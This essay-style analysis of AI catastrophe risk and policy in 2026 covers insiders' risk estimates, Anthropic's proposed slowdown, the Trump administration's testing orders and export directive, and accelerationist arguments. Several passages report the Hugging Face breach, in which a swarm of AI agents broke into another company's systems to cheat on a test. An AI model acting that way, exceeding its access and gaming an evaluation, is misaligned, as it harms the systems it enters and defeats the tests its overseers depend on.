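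Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the necessary slowdown is much longer still. He expects that researchers will need many years to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligence. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. American development would resume only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind. Lifland and Amodei both want to avoid catastrophe and worry about China, but they differ mainly in how long they think alignment will take.

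### What the insiders' numbers mean

Several people inside the companies have attached numbers to the danger, but the numbers do not measure the same thing.

| Person | Figure | What it refers to | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills everyone | The next decade |
| Altman | 10% | AI kills everyone; he calls this chance unacceptable | By the end of the decade |

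Amodei gave the 25% figure before the September essay, and The Business Times repeated it in its coverage. "Really, really badly" could include a lasting dictatorship or an economic collapse as well as extinction, so the figure does not show that he thinks extinction is more likely than Hubinger does. Hubinger was replying to Coxon's statement that the builders of AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave his figure as a personal view and allowed a longer period. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* attributed a similar estimate to the researcher who resigned, but the long version of Coxon's thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* contains no percentage.

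Altman said in an interview with Fortune that a 10% chance was unacceptable to take. This puts his maximum acceptable risk below 10%, but he did not say how far below, or how large he thinks the danger is. Reading the 10% as his p(doom) would repeat the mistake Aaronson's readers made with his 2%.

The comparison also depends on when the risk falls within each period. It is unlikely to be spread evenly, since most of it presumably comes in the years when AI first exceeds human abilities. If those years arrive before 2030, as Coxon expects, the estimate would exceed the limit. If a 10% risk were instead spread evenly over ten years, it would be about 1% a year, or roughly 3% or 4% by the end of the decade. Someone could then accept the lowest figure compatible with Hubinger's answer and remain under Altman's limit.

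In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully companies build it and how governments oversee them, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. On this view, 25% is at most a forecast of how people will behave, and it should fall if they behave better. He is right that p(doom) isn't a physical constant, but a limit is still needed, because an executive who can lower the risk must still decide what level is acceptable before training the next model.

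### Why they keep building

Someone who sees a 25% chance of disaster and compares building AI only with never building it should go ahead if disaster would be less than three times as bad as success would be good. Few people would say that extinction is less than three times as bad as success is good. The insiders therefore mostly explain their choice by comparing a world in which they build AI with one in which somebody else does.

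Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI have not deeply absorbed the risks. People at Anthropic, he wrote, understand the risks well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. He called this an arrogant gamble for a private company, arguing that accepting the race should require extraordinary confidence that there is no better course.

Amodei gives three reasons for continuing: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also thinks a careful company can improve the whole industry through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more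 interested in those practices. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that recruits can have this effect but thinks the race does more harm than good, because even Anthropic's safety practices are badly inadequate. He also finds no argument in Amodei's essay that AI can be built safely, or that Anthropic would notice if it could not. This makes the promise to stop hard to evaluate. Amodei attaches no test result or estimated probability to it, so nobody outside the company can tell how close Anthropic is to stopping.

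Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party, including China, took part. If so, Amodei is building mainly because of rivals, and his appetite for risk may be quite small. If he would still want to build, he thinks the benefits alone justify some of the danger.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed a slowdown in September, so an American company can no longer easily justify racing by saying that its domestic competitors will race regardless. Coxon thought the Hugging Face breach had made agreements among American companies more feasible. The argument about China remains, but it only supports staying ahead of Chinese companies, not all competitors.

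### How much risk the companies' own rules allow

The leading companies' safety frameworks set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks usually express the limits of acceptable risk as levels of capability instead of probabilities of harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" threshold for abilities such as hacking and AI self-improvement. In August 2026 the company said it could no longer rule out that its coming Astra model would reach this threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

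A threshold of this kind sets when developers should add safeguards, but not how much risk may remain afterward. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and one of the most common gaps was the lack of any numerical limit on tolerated risk, which left companies with that gap no such limit to put to the public for approval.

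The companies publish some of their risk judgments in words rather than numbers. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk that its models would go off the rails as "low", up from "very low", but a reader cannot compare "low" with the 10% that Altman calls unacceptable. A company's formal documents also may not always describe its real practice. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's AI safety law while keeping a separate policy of its own, and he worries that less careful companies could easily satisfy a legal requirement on paper.

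In his November essay, Amodei proposed moving part of the decision to the government. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and licensed outsiders or government agencies would test it. Officials could block a model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", but the essay leaves them to define "unacceptable". Lifland supports giving officials this power but expects bitter disputes over how to use it, since the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle them. He still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

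### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics soon asked whether the companies were warning the public or protecting their position. President Trump called the fears a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express cited the economist George Stigler's argument that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

The American Conservative makes the charge in more detail, arguing that pacing would create a cartel because rules that Anthropic can easily afford would crush new companies and perhaps the open-source models that may be its greatest long-term competition. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy,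 now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. Another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a contract with Anthropic that the article puts at $1 billion over five years.

The suspicion is reasonable, because antitrust law exists to prevent agreements like one among competitors to improve their products more slowly. But some details of the plan fit poorly with the idea that the companies are seeking protection. Amodei wants regulation to target frontier companies, which would spare a small firm that builds on existing models, though not a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules. He also wants AI companies to remain liable in court for the harm they cause, even when they have followed every regulation.

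Other people who called for a slowdown had less to gain from it. Coxon gave up his job, and the state legislators have no product to sell. Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in public, which is the opposite of hype. Neither this evidence nor a self-interested motive on the companies' part would settle how large the danger is. But such a motive is a reason to prefer versions of the plan that don't depend on trusting Anthropic, such as one in which someone else chooses the evaluators.

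### What the companies did after September

Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly without revealing the redacted material.

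These terms are better than those under discussion earlier that week, when Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. Other reviewers still have much narrower access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Mowshowitz considers the original commitment excellent but thinks it has not been fully carried out in practice. The companies also still choose their own evaluators, and evaluators can check whether a company has slowed down but cannot slow it down themselves.

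OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the breach, and it stopped training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before giving the model to a limited set of users. In mid-September, its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. These pauses delayed OpenAI in a close race, so they are better evidence of caution than a public statement. But the first two came before Amodei's essay, as did the release of GPT-6 Astra.

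Anthropic went on releasing models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, following METR's evaluation of the model, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, eleven days before Amodei proposed new limits on the industry. Altman had told Fortune in September that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to go public, and postponed its listing until 2027 while the company continued its safety work. A listing makes it harder for a company to give up revenue, because shareholders expect profits. OpenAI's postponement at least avoids this source of pressure, which Anthropic accepted by listing.

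Alongside those limits, Anthropic imposed two measures on itself. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Amodei would extend it if necessary. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

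Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The blog Tech Trenches replied that outsiders never saw the original date and cannot check the new one. Anthropic had also listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its October share filing. The blogger accepts that something was delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, but a stock index was adding the company that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

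Lifland estimated how much time the measures would gain. In his group's model of AI progress, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. If the 14-day rule applied throughout the period in which AI speeds up AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain and thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low.

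The figure of two or three days also doesn't account for what Anthropic said was the delay's main purpose. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, it has reduced a risk even though dangerous AI arrives almost as soon. But the delay contributes almost nothing toward the year or two that Amodei asked for in September. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley pointed to a bigger sacrifice described in the same essay: Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

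## The Trump administration between racing and restricting

The AI companies were asking for help in slowing down from a government that had promised to speed AI up. After returning to office in 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI oversight. That July he presented an AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", along with three executive orders on data centers, exports and what he called "woke" AI. The plan cut red tape that was slowing major projects, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US in AI* (2025). But in June 2026 the administration forced Anthropic to take its two most advanced models off the market.

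### The risk of coming second

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, made the case for speed in an October 2026 interview quoted in AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). "The risk of not being first is high," he said. He argued that falling behind would increase the dangers from America's adversaries, and that being first would make it easier to deal with them.

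This argument compares two risks, so even a very cautious person could accept it. Clayton gave no figures, but suppose for illustration that racing carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, that careful American development carries 3%, and that the risk is 8% if China gets there first. If slowing down lets China overtake with probability *q*, its total risk is 3% plus *q* times five percentage points. Racing is then safer only if *q* is above 40%, so anyone who makes the argument needs some view of *q*. The United States might also lose military and economic power by coming second, and someone who counts those losses would race at a lower *q*.

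Trump usually argues instead that the catastrophe won't happen, and he expects enormous benefits. In a post reproduced in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he wrote that AI and data centers will be the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". The magazine, which is hostile to him, adds that he has spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies with AI projects. Trump and Clayton both favor speed, but proof that AI systems can escape human control would refute Trump's claim, while Clayton could accept that proof and still want America to have the technology first.

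### The attempt to block state laws

The administration has also sought to stop states from regulating AI through preemption, in which federal law bars or overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate blocked an attempt to put such a measure in a budget bill. Opponents said it could thwart state rules on child safety and copyright. Trump tried again in November, calling for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 sets of state rules and warning that otherwise "China will easily catch us". The same day he said that America was "leading by a lot" (Sullivan 2025, *Trump urges US Congress to block state AI rules, warns it risks*).

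Congress had still not acted by December 11, 2025, when Trump signed an executive order telling the Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies to act against state AI laws. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes the order as a response to Congress's failures to act. The order could direct agencies, but it could not by itself repeal a state law.

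One good argument for preemption has nothing to do with racing. Dean Ball, the critic of the superintelligence statement, argues that developing frontier models is plainly interstate commerce and that risks to national security are the federal government's job. His argument supports replacing state rules with federal ones, but in June 2026 there were hardly any federal rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, pointed out that no federal law governed how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful systems. Mowshowitz quotes both in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. Preemption without a federal standard would in effect have been deregulation.

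### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump first responded to Amodei's September essay the day after it appeared. He told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails," but he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI, Says He Doesn't Want to Cede*, 2026).

On September 14 he went much further, calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported. Yet he also claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe, concerns are part* (2026). As proof, he said his administration had already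 stopped Amodei from doing bad things.

Vice President JD Vance said it was "a bit weird" that so many companies were begging the government to regulate them, Financial Express' *'Fear plays into China's hands'* (2026) reported. He told them that if they were "building Frankenstein" they should stop. This is a fair challenge to anyone who keeps building what they call a threat to humanity, but it ignores the companies' explanation that none of them can stop unless the others do. House Speaker Mike Johnson at first acknowledged a need for "some guardrails, some safety measures". He then said that industries can "self-regulate" and that rushed legislation would lose the race to China, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*.

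Self-regulation became the official answer on September 29, when Trump invited the industry's leaders to lunch at the White House. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord with him. It asks each company for four things:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
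3. an independent external auditor;
4. an independent board committee that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The accord has no means of enforcement. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it sets no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. It also doesn't limit how fast anyone may build. The text does allow that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei called the accord only "a start", but David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, treated it as if it had finished the job, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

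That morning Trump had promised never to "stifle" a technology that would be bigger than the industrial revolution. He also signed an order that day directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The phrase in the administration's documents therefore covers every AI system, including ordinary chatbots, not only the superhuman systems that the October 2025 statement would prohibit.

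On October 4 Trump named Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task* (2026). The force's stated purpose is to keep America in the lead, but it must also examine the risks. It has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, according to a Reuters report carried by STL.News, *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027.

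After his party's losses in the midterm elections, Trump sounded more flexible. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS in an interview broadcast on November 8, provided they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He was also open to working with Democrats on safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness*. In Ireland he had already allowed for guardrails, so the change was smaller than a comparison with the "hoax" posts suggests.

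Eleven days later, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said AI was "almost completely good" but had "bad elements" that needed careful management. News agencies disagree about what he said next. Bloomberg, in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, reported that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation". AFP, in Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, reported the phrase as "globalist regulation". Opposing robust regulation would rule out strict American laws and be hard to reconcile with the CBS interview, while opposing globalist regulation might rule out only international rules, which Trump has repeatedly rejected. Either way, he also opposed anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, so the speech offered little to supporters of a slowdown.

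### What the government did in June

The government had intervened in the industry well before these statements. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and officials began drafting an executive order on testing such models before release. A draft gave the government 90 days with each model. Sacks and people in the industry lobbied against it, and Trump called off the signing because he feared the order would be too burdensome. On June 2 he signed a weaker version with a limit of 30 days. Sacks called the new limit "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

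The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to develop classified tests of a model's hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to select those partners. The framework is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

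Ten days later, the government sent Anthropic an export control directive suspending access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company had to switch both models off for all its customers, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the directive gave no details of the security concern, but that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

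Officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it. One official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, according to Axios reporting quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1. Bove (2026) calls the arrangement a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

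OpenAI was next, releasing GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and sharing their identities with officials. It said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. Two people told CNBC that later that month the administration was deciding which organizations could use the newest models, although a White House official denied that it approves releases. ChinaTechNews reproduced CNBC's report in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

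### Licensing without a law

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in August that the result is a de facto licensing system (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for*, 2026). No single step amounts to licensing, he wrote, but together the steps let the government decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Companies could refuse a request, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic.

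OpenAI's compliance two weeks after the directive fits this account well, but it doesn't show that fear was the reason. On the other side of politics, the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, made the same diagnosis in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The order's emphasis on the word "voluntary" has a legal explanation. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly block a formal permit system with no basis in statute.

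The administration finished its framework in early August but kept it secret, whereas an ordinary license comes with published criteria and a way to appeal. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share covered models with foreign governments. In an August article, Conner warned that a president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refuse the other, but he gave no evidence that this had happened.

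Security doesn't require this kind of secrecy. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable. She notes that the government has long published the thresholds that trigger export rules, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI.

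The administration's conduct looks less contradictory if we treat hacking and loss of control as different risks. Testing under the June order covers only hacking ability, which criminals and foreign governments could exploit. Trump used the word "hoax" for the idea of AI taking over by itself. In June the government shut down two models over a jailbreak that, as far as Anthropic knew, had harmed nobody. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but Washington responded to that and later incidents with self-regulation, according to Basu. This suggests that the administration has little appetite for the risk that enemies will misuse American AI, and that it considers the risk of AI acting against everyone very low.

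Spite toward Anthropic may also explain the June directive. The Pentagon had been fighting the company in court since early in the year over the Pentagon's attempt to label it a "supply chain risk". Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that spite wasn't the only reason, because the administration had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI.

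### Disagreements within the parties

Some Republicans want much more restriction than Trump does. Steve Bannon signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. After the September warnings, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana proposed a bill that would require companies to build a "kill switch" into their models. Senator Josh Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed the 2025 attempts to block state laws, though DeSantis could oppose them on states' rights grounds without holding any particular view on extinction.

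Others on the right thought even the June order went too far. The Blaze's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI to the* (2026) complained that the order handed AI to the "deep-state bureaucracy". The writer distrusted the use of the China argument to justify government control. Supporters of a slowdown also distrust that argument, but they object to its use against government control.

In September, House Democrats demanded that Johnson cancel a planned recess so that Congress could pass AI regulations. Trahan had already proposed in the spring that the largest developers publish and follow safety frameworks, submit to outside audits and stop silencing whistleblowers. Accredited private organizations would work inside the companies and call in federal or state enforcers if they found failings. Amodei later proposed a similar arrangement, but Trahan's evaluators would have legal backing.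 She also wanted employers to disclose when AI caused a mass layoff, a harm that neither the accord nor the June order covers.

### Does the China argument hold?

The argument assumes that restrictions would end America's lead, but that depends on how long the lead is and how much delay the restrictions would cause. Amodei puts the lead at 6 to 12 months. Even if all development stopped while officials tested the model, a 30-day review would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of that, and Sacks himself said that it need not delay a release. An audit might cause even less delay. The argument is therefore much stronger against a unilateral slowdown of a year or two than against most of the rules Congress has discussed.

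RANE argues that the June restrictions on sales also threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. By that reasoning, the administration's actions worked against its goal, although Anthropic could keep training new models while the old ones were switched off.

Trump also assumes that the race will end. He told reporters in September that there would be a winner and a loser, with no "second place", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A lead of a few months is most likely to be decisive if AI soon learns to improve itself very quickly. But that is also when developers are most likely to lose control, so it is hard to believe in a decisive victory while dismissing the danger as a hoax. Clayton's version has a related gap, because being first would help America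 defend itself against hostile uses of AI but would not help much if nobody could control its own system.

China has had AI regulations since 2023, and in the summer of 2026 President Xi Jinping called for more laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control". Trump was therefore wrong to tell CBS that China "has no guardrails". These rules and statements make it harder to assume that an agreement with China is impossible, but they don't show that Beijing would hold back a project it considered vital. The New Republic reports that Beijing dismissed Silicon Valley's September warnings.

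Critics often reply that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted in The Week, argued that governments exist to solve such problems. This is a good answer to American companies that blame one another, because Congress can bind them all. But it doesn't answer the point about China, since no government stands above both China and the United States, and the two would have to reach and verify a deal themselves.

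The American and Chinese governments made a small start on cooperation in September, when they agreed during Xi's visit to Washington to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump did not want to go further, saying "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" In November 2025 he had argued against state rules because China could easily catch up. Together, these arguments leave no good time to negotiate, since they treat restraint as too dangerous when the lead is narrow and unnecessary when it is wide. Yet a country with a wide lead can offer more with less risk, and its rival has more reason to want a deal.

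The administration can also protect the lead by slowing China down. In November the Commerce Department began requiring data center operators in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries to get a license before giving customers in China access to advanced American chips. If such controls work, they lower *q*, the chance that China overtakes America while America takes more care. That would weaken the administration's case against safety rules at home.

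## Accelerationism and the case for building without restriction

Accelerationists want developers to build AI as fast as possible. The Trump administration's argument for speed depends mostly on competition with China, but the accelerationists' argument would apply even if the United States had no rival. The best-known form of their view, effective accelerationism (e/acc), began as an online movement in 2022. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that includes many people who worry about AI catastrophe.

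### The appeal to thermodynamics

Two pseudonymous writers, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, wrote one of the founding texts of effective accelerationism in July 2022. Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist whose company, Extropic, has raised $14.1 million to build AI hardware that uses thermodynamics, according to Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*.

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more energy from their surroundings and dissipate it. In their account, life does this by replicating, intelligence does it faster by finding patterns that lead to more resources, and capitalism does it across a civilization by moving resources to the organizations that use them best. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe"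 and help this process along.

A commenter on the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. The joke is fair, because a tendency in nature isn't a reason to assist it. Thermodynamics also doesn't require any particular speed. A log releases about the same energy whether it burns in an hour or rots over decades, so even someone who wanted to obey the laws of physics could build AI slowly.

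The values implied by the notes matter more. Jezos and bayeslord have no particular allegiance to biological life, and Jezos expects intelligence to move into machines to spread to the stars. Someone who holds this view might not consider it a catastrophe if AI replaced humans. In the formula *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*), *L* would then be close to zero and the maximum acceptable risk close to 100%. Such a person could agree with Yudkowsky about how likely humans are to disappear and still want to develop AI faster.

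### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote the early web browser Mosaic and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought accelerationism to a much larger audience in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). The manifesto defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and lists Jezos and bayeslord first among its "patron saints".

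But Andreessen's values are quite different from theirs. He wants the human population to grow to 50 billion or more, and he insists that people will always be the masters of technology. Human extinction would be a disaster by his standards, so his position requires the risk to be low, but he gives no figure for it. He lists "existential risk" with "sustainability" and "tech ethics" among the names of what he calls a sixty-year campaign to demoralize society, and he promises to explain to people who hold such ideas that their fears are unwarranted.

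Neither text calls for governments to exempt AI from all law. Jezos and bayeslord object to "over-regulating". Andreessen mainly attacks the Precautionary Principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until someone has shown it to be safe. He blames it for halting the spread of nuclear power, and he considers that halt perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

### The argument in five premises

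Put together from these texts and from later writing by people who oppose restrictions, the case for unrestricted building runs roughly as follows.

1. Delay costs lives that AI would save.
2. Estimates of catastrophe lack evidence.
3. Competition corrects errors better than regulators do.
4. Regulation entrenches large companies and concentrates power.
5. If careful developers hold back, others will build the technology anyway.

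Therefore developers should build as fast as they can, and governments should not add restrictions aimed at AI.

The claims about evidence and competition lower the risk estimate, because they imply that a catastrophe is unlikely or that someone will correct the errors that could lead to one. The other claims raise the risk appetite. The claim about lost lives makes success worth more, while the claims about concentrated power and other builders make restraint look worse by suggesting that it creates its own danger or fails to prevent the one it targets.

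Two accelerationist premises are hard to combine: that delaying AI leads to deaths it could have prevented, and that somebody else will build it anyway. If a competitor will deliver the cures a little later, one company's restraint leads to few deaths. Restraint leads to many deaths only if it slows the whole field, which the second premise rules out. An accelerationist can still use the first premise against a global slowdown and the second against a unilateral one, but not both against the same proposal.

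### The lives lost to delay

Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. "Murder" is hard to defend, since people who want more time for safety research don't intend anyone's death. But slowing AI down would still lead to some preventable deaths, and supporters of a slowdown too often don't mention them.

About 170,000 people die every day, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has modeled the best time to launch superintelligence. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. For a rough calculation, suppose very generously that AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points, even counting only people alive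 today. If AI prevented only a tenth of the deaths at first, because new drugs still need clinical trials, the threshold would fall to about 0.075 percentage points.

The argument works against delay that achieves nothing and against waiting decades for a very small gain in safety, but it doesn't justify Andreessen's objection to "any deceleration". Whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it would make the technology, which Andreessen doesn't discuss.

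### False alarms

The strongest argument that catastrophe estimates lack evidence is historical. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made it in a November 2023 essay that Nielsen (2023) quotes at length in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*. Since 1798, thinkers have predicted that a growing population would exhaust the Earth's resources. They have been repeatedly wrong, and their warnings did great harm. Warnings in the 1970s, for instance, helped inspire China's one-child policy and mass forced sterilizations in India. This record is a good reason to be suspicious of new predictions of catastrophe made with confidence.

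But a long run of survival is weaker evidence that technology is safe than it looks, because no species could find its own extinction in its historical record. Nielsen, a physicist who worked on AI in the early 2010s and later came to doubt that this was wise, compares technology to a genie that grants many good wishes and then a deadly last one. Until that last wish, the record would look the same as if every wish were safe. Buterin doesn't extend his argument to AI, which he thinks is more like a new kind of mind that could overtake ours than another tool.

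A lack of evidence also can't justify a confident estimate that the risk is near zero. If nobody knows how a much more capable system would behave, the risk is very uncertain. There is also more evidence now than when Andreessen wrote in 2023. In the Hugging Face breach, a swarm of AI agents broke into another company's systems to cheat on a test. The breach doesn't show that extinction is likely, but it makes it harder to say that the fear of losing control has no basis in experience.

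### Errors that nobody can undo

The argument from competition has the most theory behind it. Andreessen relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central planner can collect the knowledge needed to run an economy, because it is scattered among the people closest to the buyer. Jezos and bayeslord add the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more within it. They infer that societies learn fastest when many people try many things. Regulators, they argue, work from crude models of a chaotic system and slow this learning by making everyone do the same thing.

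For most harms this is a serious argument. A chatbot that gives bad advice loses customers, its maker fixes it, and competitors learn from the mistake. Regulators are often slower. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reports that Sacks, Trump's adviser, argued in September 2026 that the market already punishes models that act unpredictably. He also argued that after the Hugging Face breach it was simply good business for OpenAI and Anthropic to give up some power for reliability.

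Trial and error works only if someone survives the errors. In Fisher's theorem, selection raises average fitness because unfit organisms die while fitter ones reproduce. If one developer's mistake could kill everyone, the careful developers would die with the careless one, and variety among developers would make things worse because the outcome would depend on the most reckless. Sacks also points to the companies' massive exposure to product liability, but a company can't pay out more than it owns, and after an extinction there would be no court to sue in. The threat of a lawsuit therefore does much less to deter companies from taking a small risk of killing everyone than from taking a large risk of an ordinary accident.

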